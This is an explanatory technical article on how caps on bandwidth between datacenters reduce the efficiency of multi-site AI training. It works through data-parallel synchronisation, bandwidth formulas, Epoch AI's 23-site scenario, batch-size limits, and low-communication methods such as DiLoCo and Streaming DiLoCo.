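# Training efficiency lost when bandwidth between AI datacenters is restricted

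## What is lost when the link between sites is slow

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips in two or more datacenters at the same time. Developers have mostly kept each training run at a single site, meaning one datacenter or one campus whose chips share a fast internal network. The chips have to exchange huge volumes of data, often hundreds of thousands of times, and a network inside a building can carry far more than a cable to another state. But very large sites are hard to supply with electricity, and some proposals for regulating AI are based on the size of a computing cluster. Engineers and policy researchers therefore want to know how well several smaller sites can replace one large one. That depends largely on the bandwidth of the link between the sites, the number of bits it can carry per second.

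### How training works

A language model consists of numbers called weights, or parameters, ranging from a few billion in a small model to more than a trillion in the largest. Training sets their values by repeating a cycle of steps on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book on training with many chips, divides this cycle into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token, and comparing the predictions with the real text gives a measure of error called the loss. The backward pass calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

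One turn of this cycle is a step, and the text used in it is a batch. Batches have become very large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a training set of 45 trillion tokens and a batch of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 steps. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but past the critical batch size, extra tokens bring sharply smaller gains. The research group Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, relies on a finding that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the training set, so four times the data allows a batch only about twice as big.

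Optimizers differ in how they turn a gradient into a change of weights. The simplest subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam, long the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, was used for most of the weights in the V4 models and a version of Adam for the rest.

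### Two sites, one model

Suppose sites A and B train a model of 5 billion weights together. In the simplest arrangement, data-parallel training, each site starts with an identical full copy of the model and processes half of every batch. The halves contain different text, so the sites compute different gradients. For one weight, A might compute 0.4 and B 0.2.

If each site applied only its own gradient, the copies of the model would differ after one step and differ widely after a thousand. The developer would end up with two models, each trained on half the data. Averaging their weights once at the end of training is not a good fix, and Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe it as sub-optimal in *DiLoCo*.

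Data-parallel training avoids the drift by averaging the gradients at every step, with an operation called all-reduce. Both sites then hold the value 0.3 for that weight and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. With two sites, A can average the first half of the gradient and B the second. Each site sends the other the half that the other will average, averages its own half, and sends back the result. Each site therefore sends 5 billion numbers per step, which at the common precision of 16 bits per number is 80 gigabits in each direction.

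Apart from rounding, the averaged gradient equals the one a single site would have computed on the whole batch. Splitting data-parallel training across sites therefore doesn't reduce model quality, and any loss is in training time.

Developers also split a model in other ways, such as dividing each layer's arithmetic among several chips, but the data exchanges this requires usually stay inside a site. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), describes the usual method for Google's chips, which is to split the model within each group of chips that shares a fast network and use pure data parallelism between groups.

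### Throughput loss: chips that wait

If sites A and B need one second to compute a step and the link carries 80 gigabits per second, the exchange also takes one second. If the chips sit idle during the exchange, half of the running time is wasted. This throughput loss is usually measured by compute utilisation, the share of running time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for the network.

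Engineers can shorten the wait by sending gradients during the backward pass. This pass starts at the model's last layer and works towards the first, so the last layer's gradient can travel while the chips compute the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) simulated a model of the same size, with one-second steps and two datacenters. Data-parallel training needed 49 gigabits per second to reach 50% utilisation, 81 for 75% and 104 for 90%. The figure for 75% is about what one would expect if the exchange overlaps with the backward pass, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the arithmetic in a step.

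With five-second steps, 90% utilisation required only 21 gigabits per second. The traffic per step depends on the number of weights, not the step's length, so a step five times as long needs about a fifth of the bandwidth. A developer can lengthen the step by enlarging the batch, though the critical batch size limits how far that helps. Adding sites while keeping the batch fixed increases the bandwidth needed, because each site has less to compute per step and more to send. In an all-reduce between two sites, each sends the equivalent of one full gradient; among eight sites connected in a ring, each sends 1.75 times that. In the simulation, going from two datacenters to eight raised the bandwidth needed for 50% utilisation from 49 to 85 gigabits per second, even with the step held at one second.

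On a poor enough link, training loses almost all its efficiency. The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across sites in several regions of the United States, using only the minimum bandwidth available, and data-parallel steps took more than 10 to 20 times as long as they did at a single site. The team concedes that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth beforehand. A cap on the link's bandwidth would prevent them from doing so.

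### Quality loss: chips that stay busy and train a worse model

A developer who cannot get a faster link can send less data. One way is to let each site take many training steps on its own before the sites combine their changes, as in DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced. The number of steps between exchanges is the synchronisation interval, H. Another way is to send each number at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

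Synchronizing the sites less often and sending coarser numbers both keep the chips computing, but both can harm the model. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them generally does not produce the model that one continuous run would have reached. Coarser numbers lose detail. The result is quality loss, meaning that the model comes out worse than the same amount of computation would have made it at one site.

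Douillard and colleagues measured the effect of the interval between exchanges by training eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They judged quality by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%.

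A developer facing a bandwidth cap can sometimes avoid most of the throughput loss by accepting a small loss in model quality. On a link of 2 gigabits per second, data-parallel training of the 5-billion-parameter model would need 40 seconds of transmission for each second of computing, and utilisation would fall to about 2.5%. In the Google DeepMind simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo passed 95% utilisation at 1.9 gigabits per second. The team also compared the quality of 5-billion-parameter models trained both ways, using eight copies for Decoupled DiLoCo. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 62.8 on text benchmarks, against 62.5 for data-parallel training, and 47.2 on vision benchmarks, against 49.3. The text difference is small enough to be noise, but the vision difference may be real.

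How much is lost also depends on the number of model copies. Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, tested a method in which each copy sends only a small part of its weights to a few others. On constrained links, it ran faster than ordinary data-parallel training. Quality still tended to fall as copies were added, but the researchers limited the decline by having each copy exchange weights with more of the others.

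Whether a 2.9% rise in perplexity is minor depends on how much compute it is equivalent to, which scaling laws can be used to estimate. These are curves, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The curves flatten, so each further improvement of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. A small rise in perplexity can therefore be equivalent to a substantial share of a run's compute.

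### Bandwidth and latency, peak and average

A link's bandwidth and latency both affect how long an exchange takes. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link can carry per second. Latency is the time a bit takes to travel from one site to the other, and it depends mostly on distance.

Epoch AI estimated the delays from latency and bandwidth separately for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run of a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run is spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so the latency around the whole network is 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient adds only about 190 milliseconds because Epoch AI assumed links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each step involves almost 5 seconds of computing.

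Latency in this example takes up about half a percent of the step. Adding fibre would not reduce it, but it hardly matters when the sites exchange data once per step or less often. It would matter much more for a method that exchanged data at every layer of the model, because each step would then incur the 24-millisecond delay many times. For training that exchanges only gradients or weight changes, bandwidth matters more than latency.

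A cap in bits per second limits peak bandwidth, whereas a monthly data allowance would limit the average, so a developer would plan for the two differently. Suppose sites A and B now exchange 80 gigabits once every 100 one-second steps. The average traffic is only 0.8 gigabits per second, but finishing the exchange within a second requires a link that can carry 80 gigabits per second. Under a cap of 8 gigabits per second, the exchange takes 10 seconds, and if the chips wait for it, they are in use for 100 seconds out of every 110, or 91% of the time. Lengthening the interval between exchanges reduces the average but not the peak. To lower the peak, the sites have to spread each exchange over more time, for instance by sending the model in pieces while training continues.

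### Why mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth

In the examples so far, every weight is used to process every token. Many of the largest models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model as having 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, meaning they are used for any one token.

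The time a step takes to compute depends mostly on the active parameters, but the amount of data the sites must send depends on the total parameters, because a batch of tens of millions of tokens will normally use every expert and change its weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a full exchange of V4-Pro's gradient is about 25.6 terabits. A conventional model with 49 billion parameters would need similar computation per token but would send only 0.8 terabits, about a thirty-third as much. An estimate that uses the active count for both computation and data sent will therefore make the link look far more adequate than it is.

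### The question

For a given training run, a given number of sites M and a given bandwidth cap, how much effective compute remains? Effective compute is the amount of single-site compute that would have produced an equally good model. Dividing it by the compute actually spent, with idle chip time counted as spent, gives the effective-compute multiplier. To a first approximation the two losses multiply:

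effective-compute multiplier ≈ compute utilisation × share of compute left after quality loss

If chips compute 90% of the time, and the finished model is as good as one trained at a single site with 80% as much computing, the multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Two equal sites would then be equivalent to 1.44 sites. One site alone is as good as two equal sites when the bandwidth cap reduces the multiplier to one half.

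The loss from slow links matters because a limit on the size of single sites, such as one set by the electricity grid, restricts training only if several sites cannot cheaply train as one. Epoch AI estimated that the network for the 23 sites in its analysis would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. It concluded that a shortage of very large power connections is unlikely to slow AI scaling much. It still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get them, since those are simpler to run.

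The limit may also come from law. Rules based on compute depend on large training runs being detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that governments can restrict access to the chips (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that methods needing little communication make large runs harder to detect and easier to split so that no part crosses a threshold. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, included network speed in its reporting requirements, which applied to providers hosting clusters above a certain computing speed with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

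Epoch AI's favorable result assumes unrestricted links between sites, with a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second. If a cap reduced that to 6 terabits per second, the same data-parallel run would spend more than three minutes exchanging gradients for every five seconds of computing.

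## Working out the bandwidth that step-by-step synchronisation needs

The bandwidth that data-parallel training needs depends on how much data the sites send at each step and how long a step takes. An analyst can estimate both from the model size, batch size and chip speed.

### The formula

Before anything leaves a site, its chips add up their gradients over the internal network. Only one combined gradient goes out, however many chips the site has, and it contains one number for every weight:

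bits per exchange = total parameters × bits per value

The total parameter count applies even to mixture-of-experts models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from the Allen Institute for AI in which copies of the model exchange gradients for every expert, including any that received no tokens.

With more than two sites, the traffic also depends on how the sites are connected. Epoch AI assumes a ring, in which each site has links to two neighbours. The sites split the gradient into M pieces, one per site. Each piece travels round the ring while every site adds its own values, and the sum then travels on until all the sites have it. Each site sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient. If traffic runs both ways round the ring, each site sends half of its traffic over each of its two links, so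 a link carries (M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient in each direction, or 0.96 times for 23 sites. Two sites share a single link, which carries one gradient each way.

One full gradient per link in each direction is therefore a fair approximation of the traffic, though it is too high for rings of three or four sites. It also assumes that the cap applies to each link. If the cap applied to everything a site sends, it would be about twice as strict for a large ring, because each site sends nearly two gradients in total.

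The other half of the calculation is the length of a step. Computing speed is measured in FLOP, single additions or multiplications, per second. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per active parameter and the backward pass about four, which is where the 6 comes from:

step time = 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch ÷ achieved FLOP per second

The achieved rate is the total across all sites. It is usually well below the chips' rated peak, because chips lose time to memory access and communication within each site. A developer who raises the achieved rate on the same chips shortens each step and so needs a faster link between sites.

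Finally, the developer decides what share of the step time communication may take:

required bandwidth = bits per exchange ÷ (allowed share × step time)

*How To Scale Your Model* includes an example in which Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters is trained in batches of 3 million tokens on 4,096 Google chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, each step would take about 0.3 seconds. If a developer split those chips between two sites and sent one 16-bit value per parameter, each exchange would be 208 gigabits. To keep communication from adding more than 5% to the step time, the link would have to carry about 13 terabits (13,000 gigabits) per second, even for this fairly small model.

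Putting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler result for dense models, which use every weight for every token. The total and active parameter counts are equal, so they cancel:

required bandwidth (dense) = bits per value × achieved FLOP per second ÷ (6 × tokens per batch × allowed share)

A dense model ten times as large sends ten times as much data, but each step also takes ten times as long. For a given precision and allowance, the required bandwidth therefore depends only on the speed of the cluster and the size of the batch.

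For a mixture-of-experts model, the result must be multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. Tao and colleagues list the published counts for many such models. Among those from 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters, the ratio ranges from 10 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi K3, the largest on the list at 2.8 trillion parameters, has a ratio of 27.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

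Epoch AI's hypothetical training run is a very large-scale example of the formula. Its 23 sites would each draw on 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity at gas power plants, and together they would hold about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA chips. Each site would process a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity, so that all of them finish at about the same time. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and would train for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion.

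At 30% of their peak speed, the racks achieve about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Step time: 6 × 4 trillion × 1.1 billion ÷ (5.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 4.8 seconds.
- Bits per exchange: 72 trillion × 16 ≈ 1.15 petabits, or 1,150 terabits.
- Time allowed for communication: 5% of 4.8 seconds, or 0.24 seconds.
- Required bandwidth: 1.15 petabits ÷ 0.24 seconds ≈ 4.8 petabits per second.

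The network's latency of 24 milliseconds raises this figure a little, because it leaves about 0.216 seconds for sending the data, which requires 5.3 petabits per second. Epoch AI settles on 6 petabits per second, at which an exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. A dense model trained on the same chips with the same batch would need only about 270 terabits per second before latency. The difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design, with its ratio of 18.

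Most of the estimated $410 million cost of the network comes from digging. Laying the fibre would cost about $290 million, of which the cable makes up about a ninth, and switches would cost another $120 million. Doubling the capacity when the network is built would add only about $150 million, because it would take twice as much cable and twice as many switches but no more digging.

The estimate leaves out optical transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals into light. With one at each end of every 800-gigabit channel, the network would need roughly 345,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, making the network more than nine times as expensive. That is about 4% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the datacenters, and the racks would cost a further $150 billion. A developer on this scale could afford the bandwidth, but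 a legal cap could still restrict it.

### Why larger batches offer limited relief

By the formula, doubling the batch halves the required bandwidth. The trouble is that larger batches eventually waste data.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this waste by training about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss roughly follows a simple rule:

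tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, and at three times that size it needs four times the minimum. Compute grows in line with tokens, so the extra tokens directly reduce effective compute.

The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so making the batch larger can at most halve the number of exchanges. Epoch AI took its batch of 1.1 billion tokens from this research as the critical batch size for the run, so the 6-petabit figure already includes most of the reduction in bandwidth that larger batches can provide.

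A developer might well prefer a smaller batch. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, also found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, not model size. But they defined it as a smaller batch, the one that requires 20% more data than the minimum. By the formula above, that batch is a fifth as large. If the 10-gigawatt run used it, the steps would last about one second and the links would need at least five times the bandwidth.

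The 1.1 billion figure is also a long extrapolation, because Epoch AI's dataset is about 3,600 times as large as the largest that Bergsma and colleagues used. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash provides a partial check at an intermediate size. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens, for which Bergsma and colleagues' fitted curve gives a critical batch size of roughly 200 million tokens. The actual batch was about half that, which is compatible with the curve but doesn't confirm it.

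If batches could not grow beyond 100 million tokens, Epoch AI's plan could not keep waiting within its limit of 5% of each step. A step would last about 0.44 seconds, so the limit would be 22 milliseconds. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to get round the network, however much bandwidth is available. The developer would have to accept more waiting or overlap some of the communication with computation.

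Assumptions about batch size have a similarly large effect inside a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data would start to reduce the efficiency of three-month training runs at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times higher, with the faster growth in batch size that Zhang and colleagues found.

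Better optimizers may allow larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, a common version of Adam. In work at NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026) compared AdamW with two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, on mixture-of-experts models with 30 to 72 billion parameters. AdamW did worse as batches grew, while the other two trained stably with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

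In one of these tests, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when trained with Muon in batches of 75 million tokens, and 73.4 when trained with AdamW in batches of 25 million. Tripling the batch size cuts the required bandwidth to a third. It also lowered the Muon model's score on the harder MMLU-Pro from 58.2 to 55.6, though this was still above AdamW's 54.5.

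A developer who enlarges the batch to fit under a bandwidth cap also has to tune the training run again, because the old settings can't be counted on to work. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers at batches of 128,000 to 2 million tokens, far below what large developers use. SOAP was the best up to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million. The paper also tested hundreds of rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grows, and the best rule for language models worked poorly for image models.

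### The same run under a cap

Suppose a government caps each link in the 10-gigawatt run and the developer changes nothing else. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's assumptions, with 4.8 seconds of computing per step. "No overlap" means the chips wait for the whole exchange. "Perfect overlap" means computing and the exchange run at the same time, so a step lasts as long as the slower of the two.

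| Cap on each link | Time per exchange | Compute utilisation, no overlap | Compute utilisation, perfect overlap | Length of the 100-day run, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbit/s (no effective cap) | 0.22 seconds | 96% | 100% | 105 days |
| 1 Pbit/s | 1.2 seconds | 80% | 100% | 125 days |
| 100 Tbit/s | 11.5 seconds | 29% | 42% | 340 days |
| 1 Tbit/s | 19 minutes | 0.4% | 0.4% | 66 years |

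The first sixfold cut in bandwidth lengthens the run by only about three weeks. Once the exchange takes much longer than the computing, though, every tenfold cut makes the run almost ten times as long. At 1 terabit per second, the 23 sites together take roughly ten times as long to process the whole batch as one average site would alone, which is about 110 seconds. A capacity of 1 terabit per second is still 100 times that of a 10-gigabit business internet connection.

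A larger batch does little to make up for limited bandwidth. On a 100-terabit link, doubling the batch raises utilisation from 29% to 45%, but the run then needs 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, so it finishes only about 3% sooner. On a 1-terabit link, the best batch would be about 17 billion tokens, and training would still take 37 years. These figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate the rule from Bergsma and colleagues even further beyond its evidence.

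### What overlap can recover

Overlap helps most when the link is only moderately slow. In the 10-gigawatt run, the backward pass takes about 3.2 seconds. If the sites send their gradients during that pass, a link of 360 terabits per second could in principle complete the exchange in time. Epoch AI plans for about 17 times as much bandwidth because it treats overlap as a safety margin.

Developers can also run part of the exchange during the next forward pass. Khona and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's software does this inside a cluster, by having chips collect the updated weights for later layers while computing the earlier ones. If communication filled the entire 4.8-second step, 240 terabits per second would be enough.

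Below that level the chips have to wait, however well the developer schedules the traffic. Overlapping computing with communication shortens a step from the sum of the two times to the longer of the two. It can therefore at most double the speed of training, and only when the two times are equal. The gain is about 40% on the 100-terabit link and less than half a percent on the 1-terabit link.

Real systems will usually recover less. Chips often lack the memory to process their share of a batch at once, so they work through it in smaller portions, or microbatches, and add up the gradients as they go. The system Tao and colleagues built exchanges gradients once per step, after the last microbatch. If the 10-gigawatt run used eight microbatches, the last backward pass would take only 0.4 seconds, and completing the exchange during that pass would require 2.9 petabits per second. Exchanging gradients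 after every microbatch would make more of the step available for communication but multiply the traffic by eight.

Tao and colleagues also found that overlapping communication with computation can slow the computation so much that the overlap loses more time than it saves. They observed this inside a cluster, and the slowdown may matter less between sites, where each chip handles much less traffic.

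Scheduling cannot remove the remaining wait, because each step starts from weights that depend on the previous step's averaged gradient. To keep the chips busy on a link slower than 240 terabits per second, the developer has to send less data or let the sites continue training before the average arrives.

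## Synchronising less often: local SGD, DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo

The simplest way to synchronise less often is local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD). Each site takes H optimizer steps on its own, then all sites replace their weights with the average across sites. A version of this is known as federated averaging, or FedAvg, in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

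With H = 1, local SGD is the same as data-parallel training. If sites A and B both start from a weight of 1.00, and A subtracts 0.04 while B subtracts 0.02, the average of their weights is 0.97. Data-parallel training subtracts the average change, 0.03, which also gives 0.97. With a larger H, the sites compute their gradients at different weights from the second local step on, and their copies drift apart.

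A better way to combine the copies is to treat each site's total change since the last exchange as if it were a gradient, and pass the average of these changes to a second optimizer. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to earlier work on federated learning. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, applies it to language models. When Douillard and colleagues developed DiLoCo in 2023, they tried several options for the second optimizer. Plain averaging did poorly, Adam was unstable, and Nesterov momentum worked best. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which studies models trained on the same text several times, also found DiLoCo consistently better than local SGD.

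### One round of DiLoCo

A round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site takes H steps on its own data with an inner optimizer, usually AdamW. Site m ends up with weights θₘ.
3. Each site computes its outer gradient, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. The outer optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site copies the result.

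The outer optimizer keeps a running total, v, of past outer gradients. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, write its update in this form:

new v = μ × old v + Δ

new θ = old θ − η × (Δ + μ × new v)

The momentum μ sets how much of the old total is kept each round, and the outer learning rate η scales the change. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

In this example, a single weight has a shared value of 1.00, H is 3, μ is 0.9, η is 0.4 and the old v is 0.10. Three steps take the weight to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 at site A, and to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 at site B.

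- Outer gradients: 1.00 − 0.94 = 0.06 for A, and 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02 for B.
- Average: 0.04.
- New v: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.13.
- New shared weight: 1.00 − 0.4 × (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.13) ≈ 0.937.

Plain averaging would have given 0.96. The outer step goes further because earlier rounds moved the weight in the same direction.

This extra push is useful because averaging shrinks the update. Across all the weights, the outer gradients of different sites are almost at right angles to each other. The average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either of them, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* notes that the average gets shorter as more sites are added.

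*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) notes that AdamW's running averages never leave the site. Each exchange therefore contains one number per weight, as in data-parallel training. However, DiLoCo needs more memory because each site also stores the shared weights and v, making five numbers per weight instead of three.

### The 2023 result and a later contradiction

In the main 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps, made eight copies, and trained those for another 64,000 steps, synchronising them every 500 steps. The final perplexity was 15.02. Data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached a slightly worse 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. The results were about the same whether each copy trained on a random share of the text or on text about a different topic.

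Eight copies still did worse than a single model that processed the same data in small batches, one after another. That model reached 14.72 but took eight times as long to train.

A 2026 test by He and colleagues, also with eight copies and an interval of 500 steps, had the opposite result. Their model had 215 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps. DiLoCo ended with a loss of 2.802, against 2.723 for data-parallel training, so its perplexity was about 8% higher.

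Batch size is probably part of the explanation. The data-parallel run in 2023 used batches of 4.2 million tokens, four times the size used in 2026. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that large batches harm data-parallel training much more than DiLoCo. The 2023 comparison may therefore have favoured DiLoCo, so it is weak evidence that an interval of 500 steps does no harm to training.

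### Lower average traffic, same peak

DiLoCo divides the average traffic by H:

average bandwidth = bits per exchange ÷ (H × step time)

The 10-gigawatt run in Epoch AI's analysis needs at least 240 terabits per second on each link to keep its chips busy with data-parallel training. With H = 100, the average would be 2.4 terabits per second. But in plain DiLoCo the sites send everything at once and wait for it to arrive, so the peak doesn't fall. If none of the exchange overlaps with computing,

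compute utilisation = H × step time ÷ (H × step time + exchange time)

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth required at different synchronisation intervals. The table shows the gigabits per second needed to reach three levels of compute utilisation.

| Model | Assumed step time | Method | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.8 seconds | Data-parallel | 105 | 184 | 222 |
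| 10 billion | 0.8 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 10 | 16 | 49 | 153 |
| 10 billion | 0.8 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 0.8 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 405 billion | 26 seconds | Data-parallel | 127 | 222 | 324 |
| 405 billion | 26 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 10 | 19 | 72 | 184 |
| 405 billion | 26 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 405 billion | 26 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 13 |
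| 671 billion | 20 seconds | Data-parallel | 324 | 569 | 687 |
| 671 billion | 20 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 10 | 49 | 153 | 391 |
| 671 billion | 20 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 100 | 4.3 | 16 | 72 |
| 671 billion | 20 seconds | DiLoCo, H = 300 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 28 |

Step times affect the required bandwidth as much as model sizes do. The 405-billion-parameter model seems to need hardly more bandwidth than the 10-billion-parameter model only because each of its steps takes 32 times as long. If its steps were a tenth as long, all its bandwidth figures would be ten times as high. Steps of 20 or 26 seconds are also long compared with the 4.8 seconds in the 10-gigawatt run, whose model is more than a hundred times as large as the largest one here.

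The 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3, is a mixture-of-experts model, and the simulation counts all its weights as traffic.

The figures are approximate. A hand calculation for the 10-billion-parameter model with H = 100 gives 160 gigabits to send for every 80 seconds of computing. At 80% utilisation, the chips can sit idle for 20 seconds while the data is sent, which requires 8 gigabits per second, compared with 6.2 in the simulation. The Streaming DiLoCo paper used the same simulator but lists 34 gigabits per second for 95% utilisation instead of 23, with the same model, interval and step time.

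With H = 100, raising utilisation from 50% to 95% takes about 17 times the bandwidth. An exchange can last as long as the computation before it at 50% utilisation, but must finish in a nineteenth of that time at 95%, after which the link is idle until the next exchange.

### How Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic

Streaming DiLoCo makes better use of the link by dividing the model into fragments, which the sites exchange in turn. Each fragment still trains for H steps between its own exchanges. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites could exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350.

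The sites also keep training while a fragment is on its way:

1. A site sends its outer gradient for the fragment and carries on training the whole model.
2. After a fixed delay of several steps, it collects the average of all the sites' outer gradients.
3. It applies the outer step to the old shared version of the fragment.
4. It blends the result with its own current weights, for instance half and half, so as not to lose everything it learned during the delay.

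Blending the local and shared versions equally helped with two sites and a long delay, but Decoupled DiLoCo found that with more sites it was better to use only the shared version.

In the earlier example of two sites that exchange 80 gigabits every 100 one-second steps, a link of 8 gigabits per second left the chips idle for 9% of the time. If the developer divides the model into eight equal fragments, the sites send 10 gigabits every 12 or 13 steps. With a delay of five steps, each fragment has five seconds to arrive, so a link of 2 gigabits per second is enough and the chips never wait:

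required bandwidth = bits per fragment ÷ (delay in steps × step time)

Longer delays reduce this further, but not below the average traffic, which is 0.8 gigabits per second here.

In the 2025 tests, each fragment consisted of three layers from different depths of the model. For a model with 24 layers, this cut peak traffic to an eighth. Traffic can still come in bursts, though, because layers differ in size and a model may have too few of them to provide a fragment for every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes evening out the traffic by packing the model's individual blocks of weights into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. The sites exchange one fragment at every step, with a delay of two steps. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method of division had little effect on the model's quality.

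Synchronising the model in fragments also reduces the memory problem. A site can keep each fragment's additional numbers in the cheaper memory of its ordinary processors until that fragment is due to be synchronised. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the AI chips then need only about 2% more memory than in data-parallel training.

### Tests of Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard and colleagues compared Streaming DiLoCo with data-parallel training on a 1-billion-parameter model. The Streaming DiLoCo run used two copies of the model and synchronised them every 100 steps with 4-bit updates. Together, the longer interval and the smaller updates cut the data sent by a factor of 400.

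Training on 25 billion tokens over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 109 hours with data-parallel training. With an unlimited link, either method would take 0.67 hours. These times appear to be calculated, not measured. They fit the simulator's assumption that a step takes 0.1 seconds to compute, and the 16 seconds needed to send a billion 16-bit numbers at 1 gigabit per second.

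In actual training runs, Streaming DiLoCo produced models about as good as those from data-parallel training, with a loss of 2.66 against 2.67. With ten times as much data, both methods reached 2.45, and Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of three benchmarks. On the third, a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy, it scored 41.9%, against 44.2% for data-parallel training.

The next table shows how much each change to DiLoCo contributes in the simulation. It gives the bandwidth needed, in gigabits per second, for a model with 100 billion parameters, steps of 4.9 seconds and an interval of 100.

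| Method | 50% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 184 | 324 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 11 | 49 |
| With fragments | 2.4 | 6.2 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

At 50% utilisation, fragments and overlap reduce the required bandwidth only modestly, because the chips can sit idle half the time. At 95%, they cut it to about a ninth, so developers who cannot tolerate idle chips gain the most from them.

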